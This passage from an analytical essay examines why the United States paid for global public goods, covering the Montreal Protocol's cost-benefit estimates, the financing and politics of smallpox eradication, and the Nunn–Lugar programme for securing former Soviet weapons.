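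The near-identical figures for 2100 are partly an artefact of EPA's model, which was not built to handle losses above 50 per cent, so the analysts capped them there. Without the cap, the loss with no controls would have exceeded 50 per cent by 2100, and the gap between that case and the American-only case would have been wider. However, EPA also left people born after 2075 out of the comparison, which makes the American-only case look better, because they would gain least from a postponement and most from a treaty.

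The projections also assume that other countries would keep increasing their use of CFCs while a quarter of the ozone layer disappeared, which is hard to believe. If those countries had eventually acted, both the treaty and the American cuts would have prevented less damage than EPA thought. But delaying the loss would then have helped in a different way, by giving the other countries time to act before the worst of it.

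Acting alone would have been worth the cost even if EPA's estimates had been far off. The $21 billion cost is its low estimate, which assumes that industry adopts new methods quickly. Its highest estimate, for stricter rules, was $65 billion, and the benefit of acting alone would still have been 21 times that. The number of deaths is less certain. EPA estimated that regulation could prevent up to 3.7 million deaths among Americans born before 2075. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, spoke of 3 million in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Sunstein's figures from the Canadian study put the number at only 333,500 worldwide, though they stop at 2060, before most of the projected damage. If EPA's benefits were ten times too high, acting alone would still have returned more than six dollars for each dollar spent, using the $21 billion estimate.

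### Did the arithmetic drive the policy?

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol out of self-interest, because the treaty promised Americans enormous benefits at a small cost. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States later rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

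EPA published the famous table in August 1988, almost a year after the treaty was signed, and included the American-only case "for comparison purposes only", so the table can't be the evidence for this. There were earlier estimates. *Statement of Eileen Claussen* (Claussen, 1987) was prepared to give the Senate EPA's preliminary analysis of costs and benefits at a hearing in May 1987. Two days after the hearing date, Moore, an economist on the president's Council of Economic Advisers, sent the Cabinet's staff a short calculation, *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987). Moore estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer, a benefit worth $1,328 billion, and would cost no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. Moore assumed that people would not change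 their behaviour to protect themselves, and valued only an international agreement, not American action alone.

This memo is good evidence for Sunstein's view. The Council was sceptical of regulation at first but changed its position after examining the data, and the lead American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later called its study a "major break" in the dispute. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, also concludes that economic arguments played a significant part. Still, nobody knows exactly what persuaded Reagan. On 18 June he wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers", and six days later he had decided. The National Security Archive points to the Council's figures, lobbying by the secretary of state, George Shultz, and the weakness of Reagan's conservative advisers during the Iran-Contra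 scandal.

The stall of the early 1980s is a problem for Sunstein's theory, because Americans had as much to lose from ozone depletion in 1982 as in 1987. Sunstein can answer that policy follows the benefits officials perceive, and that in 1982 they thought the danger was smaller. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless documents show what officials believed at the time, as they do for 1987.

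Two published replies to Sunstein concentrate on climate change but also bear on ozone. Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, draws on government service from 1992 to 2001 and reports that cost-benefit analysis did not strongly influence American policy on Kyoto, and that agencies argued from their own mandates, values and legal duties. The 1987 Cabinet dispute, in which EPA and the Interior Department took opposite sides, looks much like this. Magraw's account explains the Council's change of mind least well.

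Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, agree with Sunstein that perceived domestic costs and benefits matter, but object that his climate estimates give too little weight to catastrophe. They don't dispute his ozone figures. Their point would strengthen the case for action on ozone, since American negotiators in 1985 stressed a theory that ozone could collapse suddenly, while EPA's projections allowed only for gradual loss.

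### Did countries cut without being made to?

If self-interest was enough, countries should have cut their emissions before the treaty obliged them to. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, tested this on the cuts of the late 1980s. In their model, each government chooses the cut that suits it best, given what the others are doing. Richer countries want more protection and can afford more, so cuts should rise with national income. The data fitted this prediction, and the pair concluded that the cuts were "entirely consistent with non-cooperative behavior".

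The result depends on weak data. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, a later re-examination, found that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that these estimates overstated the cuts and seem to have created a false link with income. When the test was repeated with figures that governments had reported to the United Nations, the predicted relationship did not hold. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the original figures were the right ones because they were what policymakers could see at the time. That supports using them to measure what each government believed about the others. It is less convincing for a government's own cuts, where what matters is how much it actually cut.

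Even accurate data could not show whether governments would have cut without a treaty, since those that cut in the late 1980s knew one was coming. The American ban of 1978 is a cleaner test of unilateral provision, because the largest user acted with no treaty in sight. But the ban was also cheap, since shoppers had already turned away from aerosols and manufacturers had substitutes such as pumps and other propellants. For the next nine years, the United States put no comparable limit on refrigeration, foam or solvents, where cuts would have cost more.

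### Other motives

DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, had dismissed the ozone theory in the 1970s as speculation, but in 1986 it supported an international freeze. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company could expect to do well against foreign rivals in the market for substitutes. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had already secretly developed substitutes. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty, so that production would not simply move abroad. EPA calculated that scarcer CFCs would cost consumers an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000, and that under production quotas this money would go to the producers.

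Commercial interest explains why American industry resisted so little, but it explains the US government's position less well, because DuPont asked for a freeze and the government demanded near-elimination. The quotas also gave producers a reason to delay substitutes, which makes it less likely that they wanted the treaty in order to sell those substitutes.

The choice of discount rate, which converts future benefits into present value, raises a different doubt about whether the United States was pursuing its own interest at all. At EPA's rate of 2 per cent, a benefit of $1 million in 2075 was worth about $175,000 in 1987. At 6 per cent it was worth about $6,000. Most of the people the treaty would save had not yet been born, so the low rate made the benefits look much larger. Sunstein notes that DeCanio's work suggests that choosing this rate showed some altruism towards future generations,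 though these were future generations of Americans.

The choice changed the size of the estimated return more than whether the benefits exceeded the costs. At 6 per cent, EPA still found that the treaty's benefits were about 12 times its cost, and the treaty was worthwhile under almost any assumptions. If acting alone brought the same 38 per cent of the benefit as before, it would have returned between four and five dollars for each dollar spent. That made it worthwhile under most assumptions, but the margin was thin enough that a large error in the estimated death toll could have wiped it out.

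Militello explains the treaty differently, as a way to impose on the world a level of protection that American law already required. This fits 1983 very well, when the United States asked others to copy its aerosol ban without offering to give up anything more itself, but it seems to fit 1987 badly. By then aerosols took only about 5 per cent of American output of the main CFCs, so a 50 per cent cut had to come from refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and solvents, which American rules had not restricted.

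But the 1977 law was still in force, and the State Department warned in 1987 that if the talks failed, the courts would probably make EPA impose cuts on American industry alone. Officials who believed this expected that without a treaty, Americans would pay the $21 billion anyway and get only a postponement of the damage, while foreign competitors carried on as before. Compared with that, the treaty cost Americans nothing extra, so even an official who doubted every estimate of cancer deaths had a reason to want it.

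## Protection that every country must complete: smallpox eradication

American cuts in CFCs would have delayed the damage to the ozone layer whatever other countries did, but smallpox eradication required every country to succeed, because the disease could have spread again from any country where it survived. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign. The United States was its largest donor but paid only about a tenth of the total cost.

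### Why one outbreak mattered everywhere

Smallpox was a viral disease that passed directly from person to person. Its severe form killed at least a quarter of those who caught it. In 1967 smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people and killed 1.5 to 2 million, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history of the eradication campaign that Frank Fenner, D. A. Henderson and three colleagues published in 1988. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, had led the campaign at the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency that the United States has since left.

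Suppose each patient would infect *R₀* other people if nobody were immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune, each patient infects (1 − *p*)*R₀* others, and the disease dies out when that number falls below one. The immune share must therefore reach *p*ᶜ = 1 − 1/*R₀*, which is 80 per cent if *R₀* is 5. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, gives the condition for eradication as min(*p₁*, …, *pₙ*) ≥ *p*ᶜ, which is a weakest-link rule because the immune share must reach *p*ᶜ in every country.

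Smallpox returned to several countries that had eliminated it. Botswana had an epidemic after travellers brought the disease from South Africa. Bangladesh had stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees carried the virus back in 1972, after the war of independence. Most rich countries had been free of the disease since the 1950s, yet they kept vaccinating in case it returned. The United States carried out 14.2 million vaccinations in 1968, and nine people died from side effects.

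### Finding the patients

WHO's first plan, in 1959, was to vaccinate 80 per cent of the people in affected areas within four to five years. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* reports that some districts in India reached 90 per cent coverage and still had outbreaks, because vaccinators with quotas to fill kept revaccinating schoolchildren and missed remote villages, slums and travelling workers. The 80 per cent threshold assumes that people mix evenly, and a high average can hide groups in which hardly anyone is immune.

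To finish eradicating smallpox, teams searched villages, markets and houses for people with the rash, isolated them, and vaccinated everyone nearby. This method suited smallpox unusually well because people could infect others only once they had symptoms, the rash was easy to recognise, the disease spread slowly, and the vaccine protected contacts at once. Isolation also reduces the number of people each patient infects, so transmission can stop even where fewer than 80 per cent of people are immune.

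From 1967 WHO asked countries to combine mass vaccination with surveillance. Within two years, 17 of 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox, which showed early on how much prompt containment could do. By late 1973 the disease remained only in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia, where search and containment became the main method. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977.

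The change of method also meant that the campaign needed more cash from donors, because searching required staff, vehicles and petrol. Until 1974, however, most gifts to WHO's smallpox fund came as vaccine.

### The Soviet proposal and the Soviet vaccine

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked WHO's governing assembly to launch a campaign to eradicate smallpox worldwide. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, a history that draws on American and WHO archives, the Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 but still counted hundreds of cases a year imported from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Manela also describes the proposal as a bid to lead in international health, at a time when WHO's main project was an American-backed campaign against malaria.

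Zhdanov promised 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which keeps in hot climates without refrigeration. The Center for Global Development describes this as a single gift, but the official history also treats it as an annual pledge. The assembly adopted the goal unanimously in 1959 but set aside no special money, and the American delegation stayed silent. For several years WHO had one medical officer working on smallpox in Geneva and four staff in the field. Even so, some 30 countries stopped transmission over the next seven years, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson's *Control and Eradication*.

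Between 1958 and 1979 the Soviet Union donated more than 1,400 million doses of smallpox vaccine, mostly through direct agreements with other governments. The United States gave more than 190 million. Soviet vaccine made up over 60 per cent of the 407 million doses that 27 countries contributed through WHO from 1967 to 1979.

The financial accounts make the Soviet contribution look small. They credit the Soviet Union with $8.8 million for 1967–79, but donors set their own values on the vaccine they gave. Those values averaged $17 per 1,000 doses, while production in industrialised countries cost $30 to $40, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history. If the Soviet contribution was nearly all vaccine, valued at the average, it would have been worth about $16 million to $21 million at that production cost. That is not far below the American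 total, and it excludes everything the Soviet Union gave before 1967. The campaign could not easily have bought the vaccine elsewhere, because it used more than two billion doses and Manela writes that only the Soviet Union had the factories to produce so many.

Soviet officials objected when Henderson, an American, was chosen to run the campaign, but they kept sending vaccine. He took care to settle problems with its quality in private.

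### Who paid

| Payer | Contribution, 1967–79 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with smallpox | about 200 | 67% |
| WHO regular budget | 33.6 | 11% |
| United States | 25.0 | 8% |
| Sweden | 15.7 | 5% |
| Soviet Union | 8.8 | 3% |
| Other donors | 17.5 | 6% |

The total is slightly higher than the usual figure of $298 million because that figure counts the $98 million of international money spent by the end of 1979, and donors gave a little more than that. The largest number is the least certain, because the official historians estimated it from the finances of Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and from less complete records elsewhere. It may be too low. Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor who worked on the Indian campaign, put India's costs alone at about $17 million a year, including lost work and the health workers diverted from other tasks.

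The American figure leaves out compulsory dues to WHO. The United States paid between a quarter and a third of WHO's regular budget in those years, which adds another $8 million to $11 million and raises its share of the total to 11 or 12 per cent.

The countries that had smallpox paid most of the cost of eradicating it, so no single power paid for it alone. The United States was the largest voluntary donor, with 37 per cent of voluntary gifts. It had the most to gain of any donor, but it gave only about 12 cents per citizen, while Sweden gave about $1.90. France and Italy paid their WHO dues but are not listed among the voluntary donors.

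The United States came closest to acting alone in western and central Africa, where it supplied almost all the international aid and the vaccine for 20 countries. Even there, African governments paid their own staff, and WHO paid for petrol, vehicle repairs and daily allowances, which American policy ruled out funding. WHO's contributions were small, but most of the programmes could not have operated without them.

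### The 26-day claim

The best-known statistic about the campaign is that the United States recovers everything it spent every 26 days. *Lessons and Benefits* takes this from Brilliant's 1985 book on India. The usual source for the American savings is a 1973 study by Sencer and Axnick, who added up what the country spent or lost in 1968 because smallpox still existed abroad. (David Sencer was then head of CDC, the federal disease-control agency.) The total was $150.2 million: $92.8 million for vaccination, $41.7 million for work missed because of vaccination and its side effects, $14.5 million for quarantine and shipping delays, and $1.2 million for medical complications, disability and early death.

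At that rate, 26 days would save only $10.7 million. One estimate of American spending is $21 million, and repaying it in 26 days would require saving about $295 million a year, almost twice what Sencer and Axnick found. Inflation probably explains the difference. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1968 and 1979, so the 1968 savings would be worth about $310 million in 1979 dollars. If that is where the $300 million comes from, the savings in the claim are in late-1970s dollars, while the spending is in dollars from earlier years, which bought more.

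Two official sources give longer payback periods. In *Eradication of Smallpox White House Statement*, Carter (1979) put the investment at $27 million and the payback period at three months. In the foreword to Ogden's *CDC and The Smallpox Crusade* (1987), directors of CDC gave $32 million and two and a half months. The last two columns of the table below show what each pair of figures implies.

| American spending | Stated payback | Implied savings per year | Share of the $298 million |
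|---|---|---|---|
| $21 million | 26 days | $295 million | 7% |
| $25 million (official history) | 26 days | $351 million | 8% |
| $27 million (Carter) | 3 months | $108 million | 9% |
| $32 million (Ogden) | 2½ months | $154 million | 11% |

The spending estimates probably differ because they cover different things. Carter's, for example, includes the overseas assignments of about 300 public health staff, and the CDC figure is close to the official history's once WHO dues are added. Ogden's version of the payback is the most reliable because it is in 1968 dollars throughout and matches Sencer and Axnick's total.

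A more serious problem with crediting all of the savings to eradication is that they began six years before the last outbreak. Ogden's foreword dates them from 1971, when the United States stopped routine vaccination while smallpox was still spreading in India, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Much of the American gain therefore did not depend on eradication, although eradication made it permanent and ended the remaining precautions for travellers.

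### Why Johnson agreed in 1965

President Lyndon Johnson pledged American support on 18 May 1965. Sencer and Axnick's figures cannot have influenced him, because they are for 1968 and were published in 1973. But Zhdanov had already made the basic argument in 1958, when he told the assembly that a global campaign would cost much less than vaccinating indefinitely. Johnson (1965), in *Statements by the President on Announcing U.S. Support for an International Program*, came close to this argument when he said that every nation had "a major stake" in eradication because none was safe while the disease survived anywhere. However, the announcement included no figure for costs or savings.

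The savings also don't explain the timing. They were already available in 1959, when the American delegation said nothing. By 1965 the malaria campaign was clearly falling short, and American health experts had begun to favour smallpox as a target. The war in Vietnam was damaging the country's reputation in poorer countries, and the United Nations had named 1965 International Cooperation Year. Manela traces the decision through government files. An official in the health department suggested a presidential statement for World Health Day in April, whose theme that year happened to be smallpox, and the White House issued it with minor changes. The pledge followed in May, as WHO's assembly met. Manela describes it as a fairly cheap and uncontroversial way to show commitment to international cooperation.

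Other accounts also emphasise politics and chance. *The Global Great Society and the US commitment to smallpox eradication* (2010) treats the pledge as part of a wider expansion of health programmes abroad, an international version of Johnson's social reforms at home. The Center for Global Development reports that officials first favoured a joint measles and smallpox programme in western and central Africa. Henderson, then at CDC, doubted that African governments could keep it going, because measles vaccine cost more than a dollar a dose. CDC offered a smallpox plan instead, which helped to put eradication on the American agenda.

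Some officials appealed to a different American self-interest. In a speech that Manela quotes, one of them set aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity" and argued that disease and poverty bred communism.

The evidence for the diplomatic motive comes from the time of the decision, while the evidence for the financial one comes almost entirely from afterwards. The lack of figures in the press statement does not prove that nobody in the government had calculated the savings. Good standing abroad is also a private benefit in Olson's sense, but unlike avoided vaccination, it comes largely from the president's promise, whether or not the disease disappears. A government with that motive has less reason to keep paying until eradication is complete, and Johnson's announcement guaranteed no particular sum.

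### Barrett's games

Barrett first considers countries that all have the same costs and benefits, each deciding what to do about its own smallpox. If eradication costs more than it is worth, no country attempts it. If each country benefits from eliminating smallpox within its borders whatever the others do, every country does so and the disease disappears without any agreement. China eliminated smallpox without international help while it was outside WHO.

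In intermediate cases, eliminating the disease may be worthwhile for a country only if every other country does so too. A country that clears its own territory while its neighbours remain infected has to keep vaccinating, so it wants to be sure that they will finish. Such countries need to coordinate, but nobody has to force them to eliminate the disease.

The most troublesome possibility is that eliminating the disease would cost the last country more than it would gain, even though the world would be far better off. Success elsewhere makes this problem worse, because fewer infections arrive from abroad and the country benefits less from further vaccination. Barrett concludes that eradication may then require enforcement, which international institutions are poor at.

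Ethiopia resembled this last country. Its smallpox was the mild form, which killed fewer than one patient in a hundred, and famine was a much bigger problem, as *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out. Nobody could compel Ethiopia to prioritize smallpox, but donors could cover some of the cost of eradication. The United States provided nearly $2 million to lease helicopters there from 1974 to 1977, and another $3 million in 1976–77.

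India had difficulty eradicating smallpox because it lacked capacity. Brilliant estimated that eradication was worth $150 million a year to India, about nine times its annual cost. India decided on a national programme in 1959, a month after WHO's assembly adopted the goal, but the attempt failed, mainly for administrative reasons. Health planners also faced emergencies and competing demands on their budgets, and they gave little weight to benefits many years away. Sweden contributed more than $9 million to the intensified effort of 1974–76.

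*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) treats the financing as a further game among the countries that could afford to help. In theory it should have been easy, since the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the cost. That figure is based on Miller and colleagues' estimate of $1,420 million in benefits a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a perpetual benefit of that size has a present value of about $47 billion, which is 483 times the $98 million of international spending and 159 times the full $298 million.

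Both ratios are on the high side. They were calculated as if smallpox would have continued indefinitely at its 1967 level, although many countries were eliminating it on their own. About $1,000 million of the yearly benefit is also a rough estimate, extrapolated from India, of the output lost through deaths. But even a tenth of the benefit would have been many times the cost.

The campaign was nonetheless short of money almost throughout. In 1966 WHO's assembly approved the first special budget, $2.4 million for the following year, by a margin of two votes. Cash gifts from all donors averaged less than $200,000 a year for the first seven years. In July 1975, when eradication was close, WHO staff expected to be $1.2 million short for 1976. Smallpox had cost the United States that much every three days in 1968. In February 1976 Henderson wrote that there was no money for Ethiopia "beyond April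 or May".

One explanation, which *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes to Barrett, is free riding among the donors. This is consistent with a theory that predicts willing payers if several countries could each have afforded the whole bill. At its 1968 rate of savings, the United States would have recovered all $98 million in eight months. If smallpox cost other industrialised countries at least 25 cents a person each year, as the official history assumes, a country of 50 million people would have recovered the $98 million in about eight years. Each country could reasonably have expected another to pay. Olson's theory leaves this risk open when a good is cheap and has more than one possible buyer.

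Doubt about success also held donors back, especially after the disappointment over malaria. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, gave nothing after 1972 for that reason. But doubt was a weak excuse for the United States in 1967. A permanent saving of $150 million a year was worth about $5 billion at the same 3 per cent rate, so paying the entire international bill made sense if it raised the chance of eradication by just two percentage points. The case for paying was weaker after 1971, when Americans already had most of their savings.

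The people who saved money were also not the ones who paid. Families, employers and shipping companies gained when vaccination and quarantine ended, while much of the campaign's money had to come from foreign aid budgets. *Lessons and Benefits* adds that governments plan only three to five years ahead, and that patients are grateful for treatment but rarely notice when prevention has spared them a disease. WHO's smallpox staff had to raise the money themselves, and every contribution took at least one personal appeal, often several.

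## Paying a former enemy to secure its weapons: Nunn–Lugar

The United States leased helicopters for Ethiopia in the 1970s because the smallpox campaign could fail in a single country. Two decades later it applied similar reasoning to Soviet weapons. A thief who wants material for a nuclear bomb needs only one badly guarded store, and when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its stores passed to governments that had little money to guard them. The Nunn–Lugar amendment of November 1991, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, allowed the Pentagon to pay for securing them. As in Ethiopia, the weakest point was inside another state, so the United States needed that state's consent and access to its sites as well as money.

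Security against theft doesn't follow the weakest-link formula exactly, since every store adds some risk. Suppose nine stores each have a 0.1 per cent annual chance of a theft and a tenth has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5.9 per cent. Halving the risk at the first nine lowers it only to 5.4 per cent, while bringing the tenth up to their standard lowers it to 1 per cent. If the owner of the tenth store keeps visitors out, even heavy spending on the other nine can't reduce the overall risk much.

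### From a vote in Congress to a dismantled missile

The Senate passed the amendment by 86 votes to 8, three months after a failed coup in Moscow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. The amendment let the Pentagon transfer up to $400 million from its other accounts in the 1992 budget year. Woolf (2001) explains in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* that several more steps followed before work on the weapons began.

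Each year the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to six conditions, including spending its own money on dismantling weapons, avoiding excessive military modernisation and respecting human rights. The State Department negotiated an "umbrella agreement" with each recipient, which gave American staff legal immunities and settled how customs would treat the equipment. A separate agreement for each project set the American contribution and both sides' duties. The Pentagon gave Congress at least 15 days' notice before obligating money, which meant legally committing it to a project. It then hired American firms and paid them as they worked, so spending lagged years behind. By January 2001 the Pentagon had notified Congress of $3.1 billion in projects, obligated $2.6 billion and spent $2.0 billion.

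Recipients got equipment and services, not cash. Contractors helped remove warheads from missiles, destroy launch silos and cut up submarines. The United States supplied armoured blankets, secure containers and better rail cars for warheads in transit.

The Department of Energy, which took over most of the work on nuclear material in the mid-1990s, improved security at buildings in two stages, which GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes. "Rapid" upgrades took 6 to 12 months and included bricking up windows, fitting stronger doors and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material. "Comprehensive" upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, cameras and computerised inventories.

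### The cost

The spending figures below come from Nikitin and Woolf (2014), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The defence budgets are round figures.

| Budget year | Threat reduction | US defence budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | up to $400 million | about $300 billion | 0.13% |
| 2013 | $1.65 billion | about $600 billion | 0.28% |
| 2014 | $1.59 billion | about $600 billion | 0.27% |

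The later figures cover four departments and many countries outside the former Soviet Union. The Pentagon's own CTR request for 2013 was $519 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the defence budget. Russia's foreign ministry said the country had received about $5 billion since 1992, as von Twickel (2012) reported in the Moscow Times.

Nunn–Lugar was close to unilateral provision at the start, because Congress authorised the money without waiting for other donors. The recipients also bore some of the cost. Ukraine, for example, paid for a plant to wash the propellant out of its old rocket motors. Other governments contributed more after 2002 through the G8 Global Partnership.

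### Why it made sense to pay

Senator Joe Biden argued in 1991 that the United States would be "assisting ourselves", not the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had more than 11,000 warheads on missiles, submarines and bombers built to reach America. A thief or an unpaid officer might also sell a weapon, or the material for one, to a government or terrorist group that would use it against the United States. A bomb needs as little as 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium, and Russia had inherited an estimated 600 tonnes of these materials combined.

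The new governments were poorly equipped to guard all this. The Soviet Union had never kept a full inventory of its nuclear material, relying instead on remote sites, close surveillance of workers and severe punishments. Those controls weakened along with the state. Auditors who visited Russian sites in 2002 for GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) photographed a room of dangerous pathogens secured by a seal of wax and string.

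William Perry, defence secretary under President Bill Clinton, called the programme "defense by other means". In the mid-1990s the Pentagon spent about $8 billion a year on its long-range nuclear forces, 20 times the CTR budget. This comparison makes CTR look like a better deal than it was, because the United States kept those forces and paid for both.

Olson's condition gives a better test. Suppose a stolen bomb would kill 100,000 Americans. At $13.7 million per life, the loss would be $1.37 trillion. The $400 million authorised for 1992 is worth about $900 million in 2024 prices, so it was worth spending if it reduced the chance of one such attack by at least about 1 in 1,500. Nobody can measure that chance, and this calculation doesn't show that CTR reduced it by that much. But anyone who thought theft was a serious possibility had good reason to pay without waiting for help. The estimate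 also leaves out damage to property and any benefit from destroying missiles aimed at the United States.

The private benefit to the United States also affected what the money bought. By January 2001 about 54 per cent of planned CTR spending was for destroying weapons and launchers, and 31 per cent was for guarding and moving warheads and nuclear material. The missiles mainly threatened the United States and its allies, whereas stolen material could threaten any country. Some American supporters of CTR thought this balance of spending was wrong, because material was more likely to be stolen than warheads. But the Pentagon preferred dismantling, and Russia's atomic energy ministry was reluctant to let Americans into the storage sites.

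Congress was least willing to pay where the American benefit looked small. Russia had declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and CTR was helping to build a plant at Shchuch'ye to destroy nerve agent. The House saw the stockpile more as an environmental problem for Russia than as a threat to American security. In the 2000 and 2001 budgets, Congress barred money for building the plant, then relented. The plant opened in 2009 and had destroyed over 2,365 tonnes by September 2011.

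### What the money caused and what diplomacy caused

The Pentagon kept a running tally of results. The table sets its count for January 2013 beside the Soviet long-range arsenal of 1991.

| | Deployed in 1991 | Deactivated or destroyed with CTR help |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | more than 11,000 | 7,613 |
| Land-based long-range missiles | nearly 1,400 | 910 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 940 | 695 |
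| Heavy bombers | 162 | 155 |

A deactivated warhead has been removed from active deployment but not necessarily dismantled. Russian officials said they could dismantle warheads themselves, and by 2001 CTR had not led to the verified dismantling of any. Congress appropriated about $2.4 billion up to 2014 to eliminate long-range weapons in the four countries that had them, or roughly $320,000 for each warhead deactivated.

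By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had no nuclear weapons left. All three had promised in 1992 to give them up but hesitated, partly because of the cost of removing missiles and bases. The Clinton administration offered to help pay if they kept the promise. Each then approved START, the 1991 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and sent its warheads to Russia.

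Money already spent can't explain those decisions. Ukraine did not sign its umbrella agreement until October 1993, and Kazakhstan signed in December. After three years the United States had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided for CTR. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that the aid delivered for destroying weapons had generally had a limited material effect, but that the programme had significantly influenced recipients' decisions. These findings can both be right, because a government can act on promised aid before it arrives.

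Some of the promised help had little to do with weapons. Several former Soviet republics had laws against disbanding a military unit until its retiring officers had civilian housing, which was very scarce, so Perry defended spending CTR money on homes. Many members of Congress thought American veterans had a better claim to the money, and Congress banned such spending in the 1996 budget.

Diplomacy offered things that CTR could not, including assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia in December 1994 that they would respect the three countries' borders. Since the assurances and the aid came in the same few years, nobody can say how much each mattered. It seems fair to credit diplomacy, including the promise of money, with the decision to disarm, and the money itself with helping to carry it out.

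American aid caused less of Russia's disarmament than the tally suggests. Russia started cutting its missiles under START before it received much aid, and the Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably have met the treaty's limits without help. Officials claimed only that the aid made the cuts faster and safer.

### Did the aid pay for new Russian missiles?

Opponents argued from the beginning that Russia would use the money it saved to build new weapons. Representative Gerald Solomon told the House in 1996 that "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". In 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the incoming defence secretary, said that Russia should not ask for more dismantling aid while building new weapons. The next budget reduced CTR's funding by nearly 10 per cent, to $403 million. The retired Russian general Dvorkin (2015) links the cut to a Republican argument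 that Russia was investing heavily in its nuclear forces and could afford to scrap its own stockpiles. The administration's review found that most of the programmes worked well, and CTR's budget rose slightly the following year.

Nunn and other supporters replied that Russia received equipment, which it could not divert to other uses. That doesn't answer Solomon's objection, because if the United States scraps a missile that Russia would have paid to scrap, Russia keeps its money whatever form the aid takes. But if Russia would have left the missile where it was, the aid frees no money. Both the strength of the objection and the programme's results therefore depend on how much of the work Russia would have done without CTR.

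Solomon's objection is strongest for missiles that Russia had to eliminate under START anyway. It is much weaker for guarding warheads and materials, which Russian officials treated as a lower priority. The Pentagon bought 123 km of fencing for warhead stores, and the Russian defence ministry said it would install the fencing itself. The ministry reportedly made little progress, so it is unlikely that it would have bought fencing with its own money.

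Even for missiles, the sums were small. Between 1993 and 2014 Congress appropriated $1.77 billion for eliminating long-range weapons in Russia, or about $80 million a year. If each dollar of aid had freed a dollar of Russia's own money for other uses, Russia would have gained each year about 1 per cent of what the United States was spending annually on its own long-range forces in the mid-1990s. The real gain was probably lower, because Russia would have hired Russian workers, who cost less than American contractors.

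Supporters also thought that Russia, if it had to choose, would build new missiles rather than dismantle old ones. The old ones included large missiles with many warheads, which most American analysts considered the most likely to tempt either side to strike first. Russia's new SS-27 carried one warhead, and American negotiators had long wanted Russia to move to single-warhead missiles.

### A slow start

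Congress had voted for an emergency programme, but the first Bush administration spent less than $30 million on it in the programme's first year. Some officials thought the aid premature and preferred to spend the money on American forces. Negotiators then had to find out who was in charge in governments that had barely formed, and the Pentagon used its ordinary contracting procedures until 1994. By the end of that year, its authority to spend $329 million had lapsed.

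Most of these problems could be fixed. The Clinton administration gave the programme more support and set up a separate office to speed up contracts, and obligations rose from about $100 million in early 1994 to $2.6 billion seven years later. The delay still weakens part of the case for CTR, because the programme delivered very little in 1992 and 1993, when the danger of losing control of Soviet weapons may have been greatest.

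### Permission, one ministry at a time

An umbrella agreement let Americans into Russia but did not give them access to any particular building. According to GAO, the results by early 2003 varied with the ministry or service that controlled the buildings.

| Type of site in Russia | American security work done | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Navy warhead sites | 33 | 36 |
| Buildings with naval fuel or civilian nuclear material | 85 | 110 |
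| Buildings in the nuclear weapons complex | 14 | 133 |
| Biological sites with joint programmes | 2 | 49 |

The Russian Navy had asked for help, but the weapons complex, which held most of the nuclear material, kept Americans out of nearly three quarters of its buildings. Some Russian officials wanted to inspect American facilities in return. American contracting rules required staff to check that recipients were using the equipment properly. In January 2003 the United States also generally ruled out work at sites with deployed warheads, for fear of improving Russia's military capability.

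The aid gave the United States little leverage over Russia. In 1996 and 1997 members of the House tried to tie it to Russian conduct, such as the war in Chechnya and missile sales to China, and narrowly lost both votes. Their opponents argued that $400 million a year was too little to change Russian policy and that ending the programme would damage American security. A threat to end it was hard to believe for the same reason, as it would be from any state that pays for work because it benefits from it.

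With patience, the Americans gained more access. Agreements in 2003 opened some warhead stores, and in 2005 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to speed up the work. Both American departments reported finishing their planned upgrades at warhead stores by the end of 2008. Russia never opened two warhead-manufacturing sites that held hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material, so the Americans could not find out whether the sites were well guarded.

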